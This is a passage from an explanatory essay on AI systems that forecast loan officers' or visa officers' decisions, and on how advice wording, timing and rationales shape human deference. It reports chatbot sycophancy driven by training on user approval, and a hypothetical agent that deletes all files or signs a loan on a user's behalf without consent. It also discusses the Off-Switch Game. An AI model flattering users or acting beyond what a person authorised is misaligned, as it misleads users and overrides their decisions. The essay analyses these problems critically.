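A higher court can also overrule a precedent, and that one ruling outweighs all the earlier ones. A fitted model, by contrast, gives every case equal weight. If the officer decides after long thought that the old policy was wrong and lends to the plumber, her record changes from 80 refusals in 100 cases to 80 in 101, and her forecast chance of refusing the next applicant falls from 80% to 79%. The model also gives a refusal she copied from its output as much weight as one she thought about for an hour. Copying the output adds no new reason to refuse, just as following a precedent adds no new reason for it.

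Courts have followed bad precedents for generations, and judges sometimes give reasons that aren't their real ones. But a losing party can publicly challenge the stated reason, and a judge who is persuaded has the power to abandon it.

A bank could let a named committee overrule a pattern its lending model has learned, and then have developers remove the old refusals that depended on that pattern before they fit the next model. To find those refusals, the bank would need to know why officers made them, but most lending records contain only the decision. If officers wrote a reason beside each refusal, such as "short accounts, invoices unverified", developers could later identify which ones to remove.

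## How wording, timing and detail change the effect of advice

A bank can change how much a choice model influences its officers without retraining the model. It can reword the output, show it later or less often, add reasons, or hide it. Researchers have tested most of these changes, but nearly always with outcome models or general-purpose AI, so the results apply to choice models only by analogy.

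### A recommendation or a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test of wording. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight call summaries from a fictitious crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

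One group decided without advice. The others saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained in two versions. The biased version was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. Some participants saw the advice as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", and others saw it as a flag for risk of violence. When the model favoured medical help, the recommendation group saw a recommendation to send it and the flag group saw no flag.

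Participants who decided alone showed no significant bias. Clinicians who saw the biased model's recommendations were more likely to call the police for African-American men (an odds ratio of 1.54) and for Muslim men (1.49). For example, if they called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men in similar situations. Non-experts showed the same pattern, with odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.72. When the same model's output appeared as flags, neither group showed a significant bias.

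The next table gives the effect of the model's suggestion itself, as an odds ratio for calling the police when the model favoured calling. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

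Flags from the biased model had no detectable effect on clinicians or non-experts. Flags also weakened the effect of the unbiased model's advice. Clinicians still followed its flags to some extent, but non-experts did not significantly follow them, so for non-experts, flags seem to have reduced deference to good and bad advice alike. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model advised calling the police so often that clinicians found its advice unreasonable.

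The clinicians' odds ratio for African-American men was 1.12 with the biased model's flags and 1.54 with its recommendations, but this difference is less certain than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for flags runs from 0.76 to 1.65 and so includes 1.54. The evidence that clinicians followed the biased model's flags less than its recommendations is much stronger, because the confidence intervals for how much they followed each don't overlap.

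The experiment also changed more than the wording, because the recommendation groups saw advice about every call and the flag groups saw a message about only some. The flag was a forecast of violence, which participants could check against the call summary. They could have checked a forecast like "You would probably call the police" only against their own habits. The result therefore doesn't show that a bank could weaken a choice model's influence by rewording "Refuse" as a forecast of the officer's decision.

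### How people read "more likely"

Many systems hedge their output with a phrase such as "more likely". In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that the person pictured was over 21. They then read an AI's message, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. By the rules of probability, "More likely Over 21" should move someone's estimate from 50% to 80%, from 10% to 31%, or from 90% to 97%, so the message should matter most to people who are unsure.

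Participants instead changed their estimates most when the message contradicted a confident view, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when they already leaned the same way. On average, people who had put the chance at about 62% or higher didn't respond to "More likely Over 21". They may have taken the phrase to mean only that the chance was above one half, which they already believed. These patterns appeared whether or not the researchers had told participants how accurate the AI was, although individuals varied a lot.

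If loan officers read "You are more likely to refuse" in the same way, the message will most affect an officer who is confident that she should lend, and barely affect one who is already leaning towards refusal. The confident officer may be confident because she knows something the model doesn't, such as that the plumber works only for the local council. The message would then remove some of the officers' departures from habit, including well-founded ones, without making them any surer about their other decisions. In the lending experiment with coarse signals, a similarly brief message improved decisions, but it came from a good outcome model.

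### Before or after the first answer

A bank could ask the officer for a decision before showing her the model's output. In Green and Chen's experiment on pretrial risk, people predicted most accurately when they made their own prediction first, then saw the model's and could revise. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports from the same data that the person's first prediction was already more accurate than the model's in 36% of cases, and that seeing the model's prediction made the person's worse in 32% of those. So even under the best arrangement, the advice made a better prediction worse in about one case in nine.

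Answering first makes the officer form a view of her own and gives the bank a record of it. It may also make her reluctant to change her mind. The Colombian loan committees almost never revised a provisional decision after they saw the score. Whether that helps or hurts depends on whether the officer's first answer tends to be better than the model's.

### Advice in some cases only

Noti and Chen also tested whether a system should advise people only when the advice is likely to help. They took 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people about whether defendants would break their release terms, and marked those where the risk algorithm had been more accurate than the person. They then trained a second model to identify such cases from the defendant's details, the person's first prediction and the algorithm's prediction.

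In a new experiment, 1,096 people recruited online each made predictions about 50 defendants. Everyone answered before seeing the algorithm's prediction, which different groups then saw at different times. The table shows the results. The accuracy score is 1 minus the average squared error, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The last column is the researchers' measure of how much the advice influenced people when they saw it.

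| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Accuracy score | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

Selective advice worked slightly better than constant advice. The last row, which required knowing the outcomes in advance, shows how much a better second model could add. The third row is the most surprising, because people gave occasional advice far more weight even when its timing was random and so was no reason to trust it more. They may have assumed there was a reason for showing it.

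Selective advice improved average accuracy, but it also changed the kind of mistake people made. With it, they wrongly expected a violation from 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, down from 53% without advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, up from 36% without advice and 42% with constant advice. A court that worried mainly about missed violations might prefer constant advice, or none.

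A bank couldn't build this system from a choice model alone, because the second model used outcomes to learn when people tend to be wrong. A choice model can only detect when an officer departs from her usual decisions. If the bank showed her the forecast only in those cases, she would see nothing when she refused applicants out of habit, but would get a message when she tried to lend to the plumber. The Chinese software that warns judges about unusual drafts works in much the same way.

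It would make more sense for the bank to prompt her to look again when she follows her habit but an outcome model predicts that the applicant will repay.

The officer can also infer something from a selective system when it shows nothing. If she knows that it shows a message only when its advice differs from her judgment, she may treat a blank screen as approval and stop checking. Withholding advice can relieve the pressure created by recommendation-dependent preferences only if she doesn't treat the blank screen as another recommendation.

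### Reasons that persuade without improving decisions

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how giving reasons with advice changes its effect. They ran the experiment at MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. There, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 health proposals met the minimum standard for the next round. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with such recommendations plus a written rationale.

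Screeners who received AI advice, with or without a rationale, were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who received none. The rationale made no significant difference when the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts. On subjective criteria, which depended on their own opinion, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. Experts were affected as much as non-experts.

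*Innovating with Generative AI* reports that in the 2026 version of Lane's study, AI recommendations improved the quality of screening when given alone but not when given with rationales. Screeners complied more when they saw the rationales. The paper therefore suggests withholding AI rationales when people screen ideas. Nobody can look up whether an early proposal deserved to pass, so quality is hard to judge in this setting and the result may not apply to loans or diagnoses.

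A plausible explanation from Lane and colleagues is that GPT-4's rationale can make a poor recommendation sound well founded. The rationale is more text from the same process that produced the recommendation, and it need not describe how the model reached its verdict. Screeners who clicked their mouse more while considering an objective reason to fail a proposal were more likely to override the AI, especially if it had given a rationale. They may have found a flaw by looking harder, or they may have disagreed from the start and looked for supporting evidence.

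Reasons helped the loan evaluators in Wang, Zhang and Lu's field experiment, but those reasons came from the algorithm itself. A bank that added a chatbot's rationale to a model that predicts a loan officer's choices would be giving her reasons from a separate source. The chatbot could write a persuasive paragraph about the risks of lending to new businesses even if the model predicted a refusal because she had refused 80 of the last 100 such applicants. Telling her about the 80 refusals would be more accurate, though less persuasive.

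### What Canadian visa officers see

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses a choice model but limits what it passes on to officers. Since 2018 it has used machine learning to sort applications for visitor visas, at first from China and India and since 2022 from everywhere outside Canada. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that a tool can scan past applications to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. The House of Commons Committee on Citizenship and Immigration describes the process for visitor visas:

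1. The system applies rules that experienced officers have written to pick out complex applications, which officers then review in full.
2. It sorts the rest into three tiers, using rules that IRCC described as "derived from thousands of past officer decisions".
3. It automatically approves the eligibility of applicants in the simplest tier. Officers assess the eligibility of the other two tiers in the usual way.

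An officer then checks whether each eligible applicant is admissible, for example by looking for a criminal record, and makes the final decision. IRCC's tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal. A forecast that officers would approve an application can therefore settle part of the decision, but a forecast of refusal only sends the application to a person.

IRCC says that sorting applications isn't meant to influence officers, but its general descriptions of the visitor visa system don't specify whether officers see an application's tier. It gives more detail about a different tool, which sorts work permit applications using staff-written rules rather than machine learning. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), officers receive a spreadsheet that includes each application's triage result, presented "in a neutral way". Their manual states that the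 triage groups don't indicate an applicant's risk, and they are trained not to let the result influence them. The document presents these measures as protection against automation bias but gives no evidence of how well they work.

IRCC uses a tool that looks for patterns in confirmed cases of fraud. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), the department uses these patterns to choose applications for further checks, but doesn't share the tool's outputs directly with the officers who decide those applications. This is meant to stop officers from refusing an application just because the tool flagged it.

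Even when the system's output is hidden, an officer who has to assess an applicant's eligibility can infer that the system didn't approve it automatically. IRCC trains officers that this doesn't mean they should refuse. Officers may also see "risk indicators" in Chinook, a separate program that gathers information from an application into a spreadsheet. The House of Commons Committee on Citizenship and Immigration reports that officers refused 42% of the visitor visa applications they processed with Chinook in 2021, compared with an average of 26%. This is weak evidence about Chinook's effect, because officers used it only for applications from abroad, while the average included applications from within Canada.

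IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that, as a check, officers fully review some of the applications chosen for automatic approval. The committee puts the share at 10% of the simplest tier each day. If the officers don't know which applications these are, their decisions are close to the unassisted decisions a bank would need to measure deference. But the comparison shows only whether the system agrees with officers, so, as at St George's, it can't detect a prejudice that both share. The law professor Gideon Christian told the committee that an algorithm trained on biased decisions would "simply regurgitate those biases".

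The sorting can also affect applicants without influencing any officer's judgement. The system makes assessing the eligibility of simple applications 87% faster, so people whom officers have often refused may wait longer, even if officers eventually treat them fairly. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the official impact assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit. They argue that the impact assessment doesn't adequately capture the harm of waiting, and that applicants try to work out the criteria by comparing their cases.

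New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari, who says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them. A forecast could influence an officer who is about to decide, which is a good reason to hide it from the officer but not from the applicant. IRCC could tell applicants their tier after the decision.

### The comparison nobody has made here

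None of these studies compares "You would probably refuse this applicant" with "I recommend refusing this applicant", and it isn't obvious which would have more influence. The hotline experiment suggests that officers might follow the forecast less, since it doesn't recommend an action. An officer might also worry less about being blamed for departing from a forecast than from a recommendation. But borrowers in Bauer and Gill's experiment moved towards predictions of their own behaviour, and an officer may find it easier to accept a view that she believes she already holds.

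A bank could test this as follows:

1. Fit a choice model to each officer's unassisted decisions, so that the forecasts really are about her.
2. Choose past applications whose results are known. Include many on which the officer is likely to disagree with the model, and some on which following it would be a mistake.
3. Randomly assign each officer to one of the two wordings. Show her that wording in some cases and nothing in others, again at random.
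4. Record her decision, how long she takes, and whether she opens the applicant's file.
5. Ask her afterwards what she thought the output was based on.

Each officer should see only one wording, as participants did in the hotline experiment, because someone who saw both might guess the test's purpose. The cases where she sees no output show how often she would have agreed with the model anyway. The last step matters because she might take "You would probably refuse" as a warning that the applicant is risky. The bank would also have to explain the experiment afterwards, since the "recommendation" would be based only on a forecast of her choice.

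The number of decisions the bank needs to compare the two wordings depends heavily on which cases it chooses. Suppose officers defer to the recommendation 60% of the time and to the forecast 40% of the time. If they would agree with the model in 85% of cases anyway, they will agree with it 94% of the time when shown a recommendation and 91% when shown a forecast. The bank would need about 1,200 decisions with each wording for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If it chose cases on which officers would agree with the model only half the time anyway, those rates would be 80% and 70%, and it would need only about 290 decisions with each wording. Both figures are minimums, because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other.

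*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, proposes similar experiments that compare people working alone with people who see a prediction, either with or without a rationale linked to evidence. It also recommends measuring how serious people's errors are, which would be useful here because a wording that prevents ten small mistakes could still be worse if it leads to one very expensive loan.

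The bank should also vary whether a manager reviews overrides. An officer may feel free to ignore "You would probably refuse" in an experiment, but follow it once she has to explain every override.

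## What an AI adviser should say about its own output

A bank can tell its officers whether they are reading a forecast or a recommendation without waiting for that experiment. Developers sometimes present one number as both. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) describes a neural network that uses doctors' past choices to predict which therapy doctors would choose for a breast cancer patient. Its developers wrote that, for physicians, "these probabilities can be interpreted as recommendation scores". An 80% chance that doctors would choose a drug then looks like a score of 80 in its favour, although the prediction isn't based on how patients fared.

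### What the user needs to know

A loan officer who reads "Refuse: 80%" needs to know what the 80% measures. It could be the chance that she would refuse, the chance that the borrower will default, or only how strongly a language model favours one word over another. OpenAI's *Decisions* describes a tool for making a model select from fixed options, which a bank could set to "lend" and "refuse". But Tahir (2026), in *Build your own decision model*, warns that without extra training, the probability a language model gives an option likely reflects its confidence about the next piece of text, not the chance that the option is correct.

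If the number does forecast a decision, the officer needs to know whose decisions the model learned from and how old those decisions are. "Officers usually refuse" could describe her, her branch or another bank's staff. If the decisions date from before the bank could check invoices, the forecast may reflect a worry that no longer applies.

She also needs to know whether AI had already influenced those decisions. Suppose the forecast is based on 100 of her decisions, and she made 60 of them with an earlier forecast on the screen. If she deferred in 80% of those cases, 48 of the 100 decisions repeat the earlier model's output. The bank can't identify those 48, but it can identify the 60 if it recorded what she saw.

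Finally, she needs to know whether the bank, or the system on its behalf, also endorses refusing, and why. A choice model can't supply this. If nobody has assessed whether refusal is the better decision, the screen should show that too.

### A lender's assistant in three versions

Suppose the plumber's application for £20,000 reaches the officer's screen. A forecast-only assistant could display:

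> You would probably refuse this application (80%). This is a forecast, not advice. It is based on your decisions on 100 applicants with less than three years of accounts, all made before the bank introduced this system.

The bank can test this forecast against the loan officer's unassisted decisions. It would be useful to a manager planning the branch's lending, or to an auditor looking for prejudice. It is much less useful to the officer, who has to decide whether she should refuse.

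A recommendation-only assistant could display:

> The bank recommends lending. The estimated chance of default is 6%, and loans like this are profitable when that chance is below about 11%. The estimate is based on applicants the bank accepted in the past. It does not measure whether this applicant can comfortably afford the repayments.

This gives her something to argue with. She could object that 6% may be too low because the bank accepted only the most reliable people with short accounts. Or she could accept the 6% and still refuse to lend the full amount, as the three underwriters did when they noticed the plumber's difficult January.

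The third version combines the two and states their disagreement:

> You would probably refuse, based on your past decisions. The bank recommends lending because the estimated chance of default is 6%, below the break-even point of about 11%. Do you know something about this applicant that isn't in the repayment records?

She has a reason to override the recommendation if she knows that the plumber forged an invoice, but if she finds only that she usually refuses people with short accounts, she has reason to reconsider that habit. The other two versions don't prompt this comparison.

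The bank could do better still by asking for her provisional decision first. It could then tell her, "You have decided to refuse, but the bank recommends lending," and leave out the forecast. A forecast of her decision is useful here only when getting the real decision would take too long.

The bank should explain agreement between the two models as carefully as disagreement. If both models' outputs favour refusal, they are not independent evidence for it, because the officers' habits also determined which loans the outcome model could learn from.

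### When a guess at approval looks like advice

Chatbots' answers are often worded as recommendations, but forecasts of human approval helped to shape them. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People often prefer good advice, but they also like to be told that they are right.

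Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. User approval was a poor test for excessive flattery, much as agreement with the panel was a poor test of the program at St George's.

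*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received sycophantic responses about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Newer models may flatter less, but developers who train on users' ratings still have to deal with users who reward flattery.

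People don't always choose the adviser who agrees with them, though. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers answered each one:

- one recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, for reasons based on those values;
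- one recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared about less;
- one used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite option.

When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the one arguing for the opposite option 40% of the time, the one that matched both their values and the favoured option 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the option 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view grounded in what they care about.

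This is weaker evidence of a taste for disagreement than it seems. Two of the three advisers recommended the favoured option, and together they received 60% of the choices. The researchers also inferred that option from the questionnaire rather than asking participants what they would do, so some people who picked the "opposing" adviser may have agreed with it.

The preference for the opposing adviser also disappeared when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. Participants rejected every adviser more often as the AI's role grew, from 12% of cases when it would only be consulted to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting tasks involved the same situations, but the drafting tasks involved different ones. An AI whose advice is welcome therefore doesn't necessarily have permission to carry it out.

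Labelling each answer as a recommendation isn't enough to solve this problem, because the chatbot may be unable to tell how far training on approval influenced the answer. A user can run a rough test. The loan officer could describe the plumber's application and say she is inclined to refuse, then give the same facts in a new conversation and say she is inclined to lend. If the chatbot firmly agrees both times, its agreement is weak evidence that she is right. A small difference between the answers would be less worrying, because an experienced officer's inclination is itself some evidence about the applicant.

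### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to handle these problems. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should avoid sycophancy and express no more or less confidence than it has. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implications. By that standard, it would be dishonest to show "Refuse" to an officer who will take it as advice when it is only a forecast of her choice, even an accurate one.

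The constitution also allows Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes clear that it isn't vouching for that framework. For example, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. "You would probably refuse" can be honest in the same way, as long as the officer understands that the system isn't vouching for her habits.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect users' "right to reach their own conclusions through their own reasoning process". They also want it to infer unstated wishes, such as a programmer's wish to keep using the same coding language, without assuming too much about what someone "really" wants. They want it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

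OpenAI published the current version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Model Spec's five values include honesty and human agency, where human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

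*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance that a model may help a user think about something she could later regret, such as sending an angry email. But the model should not "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision" that she has already made. The distinction between forecasting a choice and making it therefore applies to a person's future views as well as her present ones. An assistant that confidently predicts she will regret the email may warn her, but it shouldn't secretly leave the email unsent.

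KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that, under the new Spec, a model should also distinguish what a user said in earlier conversations from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. If the user asks how her personal context was used, the model should answer fully and accurately.

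These documents describe aims, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always meet them. The documents also leave hard cases open. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult.

### When an agent should ask

An AI agent can act on a forecast without showing it to anyone. If it sends the plumber a refusal letter because the officer would probably have approved it, the officer hasn't deferred to the forecast, because she never saw it. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop". It said models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and ask questions where appropriate.

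A simple rule helps to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Let p be the probability that the agent has correctly predicted what the person wants, L the loss if it acts on a wrong prediction, and c the cost of asking. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. If asking would prevent the whole loss, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose an agent is about to pay a bill. A mistaken payment would cost £100, and answering a question would take £2 worth of the user's time.

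| Forecast accuracy (p) | Expected loss without asking | Cost of asking | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | £5 | £2 | Ask |
| 0.99 | £1 | £2 | Pay without asking |

The agent should ask whenever p is below 98%. The rule also explains an example that KIberblick reports from the new Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. The change makes fraud more likely, so p falls, and the user may never recover money sent to a fraudster, so L rises.

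However, the rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, which usually comes from old data. If the user's circumstances have changed and the true figure has fallen from 99% to 97%, the expected loss is £3 and the agent should ask. An average can also hide cases where the agent should ask. An agent could be right every time on the 95% of bills that are routine and only 80% of the time on the rest, which makes 99% overall. It should pay the routine bills without asking, but ask about the unusual ones, where the expected loss is £20.

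The user's answer to an agent's question is also new evidence about what she wants. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she no longer wants a subscription, and the agent would make ten £100 payments before she noticed. The expected loss is £10, so a question that costs £2 to ask is worth asking once, though it wouldn't be worth asking about a single payment, where the expected loss is £1. An agent that never asks gets no new unassisted decisions to learn from. Its developers shouldn't count the user's silence as approval.

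A question is worth less if the user doesn't read it. If she catches only 30% of mistakes when asked, and the agent is 95% accurate, asking prevents an expected loss of £1.50, which is less than the £2 it costs to ask. This is a reason for the agent to ask fewer and clearer questions rather than to act freely, and to avoid wording such as "You would normally approve this. Approve?"

Most seriously, the rule ignores the person's authority to decide. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that the plumber would accept an offer of £14,000. A wrong acceptance would cost him £1,000 and asking would cost £2. The expected loss from accepting without asking is £1, less than the cost of asking, so the rule would have the agent sign the loan agreement. But the plumber hasn't agreed to borrow anything, and a correct prediction that he would doesn't change that. If he had told the agent in advance to accept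 any offer on certain terms, signing would carry out a decision he had already made. The rule therefore suits only choices that the person has handed over to the agent.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a more general version of the problem. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is unsure what she wants and she chooses well, waiting is at least as good as the other two options, because she will allow useful actions and stop harmful ones. That advantage disappears if the robot is certain of her wishes, just as (1 − p) × L is zero when p is 1. Waiting can be worse if she makes too many mistakes.

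### Would labels make any difference?

An officer with 60 files to finish may not read a note about training data, and general warnings about AI error had an uncertain effect in Vicente and Matute's experiment. The sentence she has to read anyway should therefore make clear whether the output is a forecast or a recommendation, as in "You would probably refuse" or "The bank recommends refusing". The bank can show the other details on request. It should keep them even if officers rarely look, because auditors need them to investigate mistakes and developers need them to avoid retraining on assisted decisions.

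Someone can also understand a label and still be influenced by the forecast. The officer may take a forecast of refusal as a hint that something is wrong with the plumber, as the experiments on presentation suggest she might. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides related evidence about chatbots. In the study, 240 people ranked three similarly attractive stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers had assigned the AI's recommended ranking in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.

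For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments to fit their demographic details and values. This raised the share who reconsidered their rankings from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved their rankings closer to the AI's. The recommendation and evidence were the same with or without this framing. Participants noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced by it, but they didn't rate the AI as significantly more correct or trustworthy.

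The experiment didn't test a label that separates a forecast from a recommendation, but it does show that people can notice an influence without resisting it. So even with such a label, a bank that wants the officer's own view should ask for it before showing the forecast. Given the SCHUFA ruling, labelling the output "forecast only" may not protect a lender whose staff nearly always follow it.

Zeiser's deeper objection is that even purely descriptive outputs contain value judgements. He is concerned with whether a decision is a person's own, in the sense that it reflects her values. His example is Susan, a recruiter who cares about diversity and team spirit and uses an AI to rank applicants. If she follows the ranking without knowing how it weighs experience against those qualities, the result may reflect values she never endorsed. She could still be blamed for a bad hire, but the decision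 is less her own. For the decision to be hers, she has to understand what the AI treats as valuable, even if it happens to share her values.

One remedy is to have the AI provide only facts and leave the decision to the person. Zeiser thinks this helps but doesn't remove the problem, because developers still have to decide what to measure, which data to use and what counts as fair. The plumber's 6% chance of default depends on such choices. If the bank counted a loan as a success only when the borrower could comfortably repay it, it would get a different number, and possibly a different recommendation.

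This objection can apply even when a choice model learned its values from the officer's own decisions. Her record may be out of date or contain prejudices she never noticed, and telling her that a forecast is based on it could make an old prejudice feel like her considered view. She needs to see which facts the forecast depends on and decide whether she still thinks they should matter.

A label can't list every value judgement in a model, but it can give the ones most likely to change the decision, such as what counts as default and whose losses the bank included. Zeiser suggests that ownership of a decision comes in degrees, so such a label would make the decision more the officer's own, though not entirely hers.

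### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act already covers part of this. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Because the requirement covers information as well as recommendations, it applies to forecasts as well as explicit advice.

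The Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, helping judges apply the law and helping officials examine visa applications. The exemptions include one for some systems that only detect departures from past patterns of decisions. But a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, so a lender probably couldn't use that exemption for a model that assesses the plumber.

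The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026, as the date Article 14 would start to apply to these uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to December 2, 2027, at the latest. A lender should check the Act's current text before relying on either date.

Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a provider to say whether an output predicts a person's decision or an event. But the duty to make correct interpretation possible is a good reason to say so, since an officer who mistakes a forecast of her own refusal for a forecast of default has misread the output. The article also sets no limit on how often staff may defer to the system, so a bank could train every officer to recognise automation bias and still have them defer 80% of the time.
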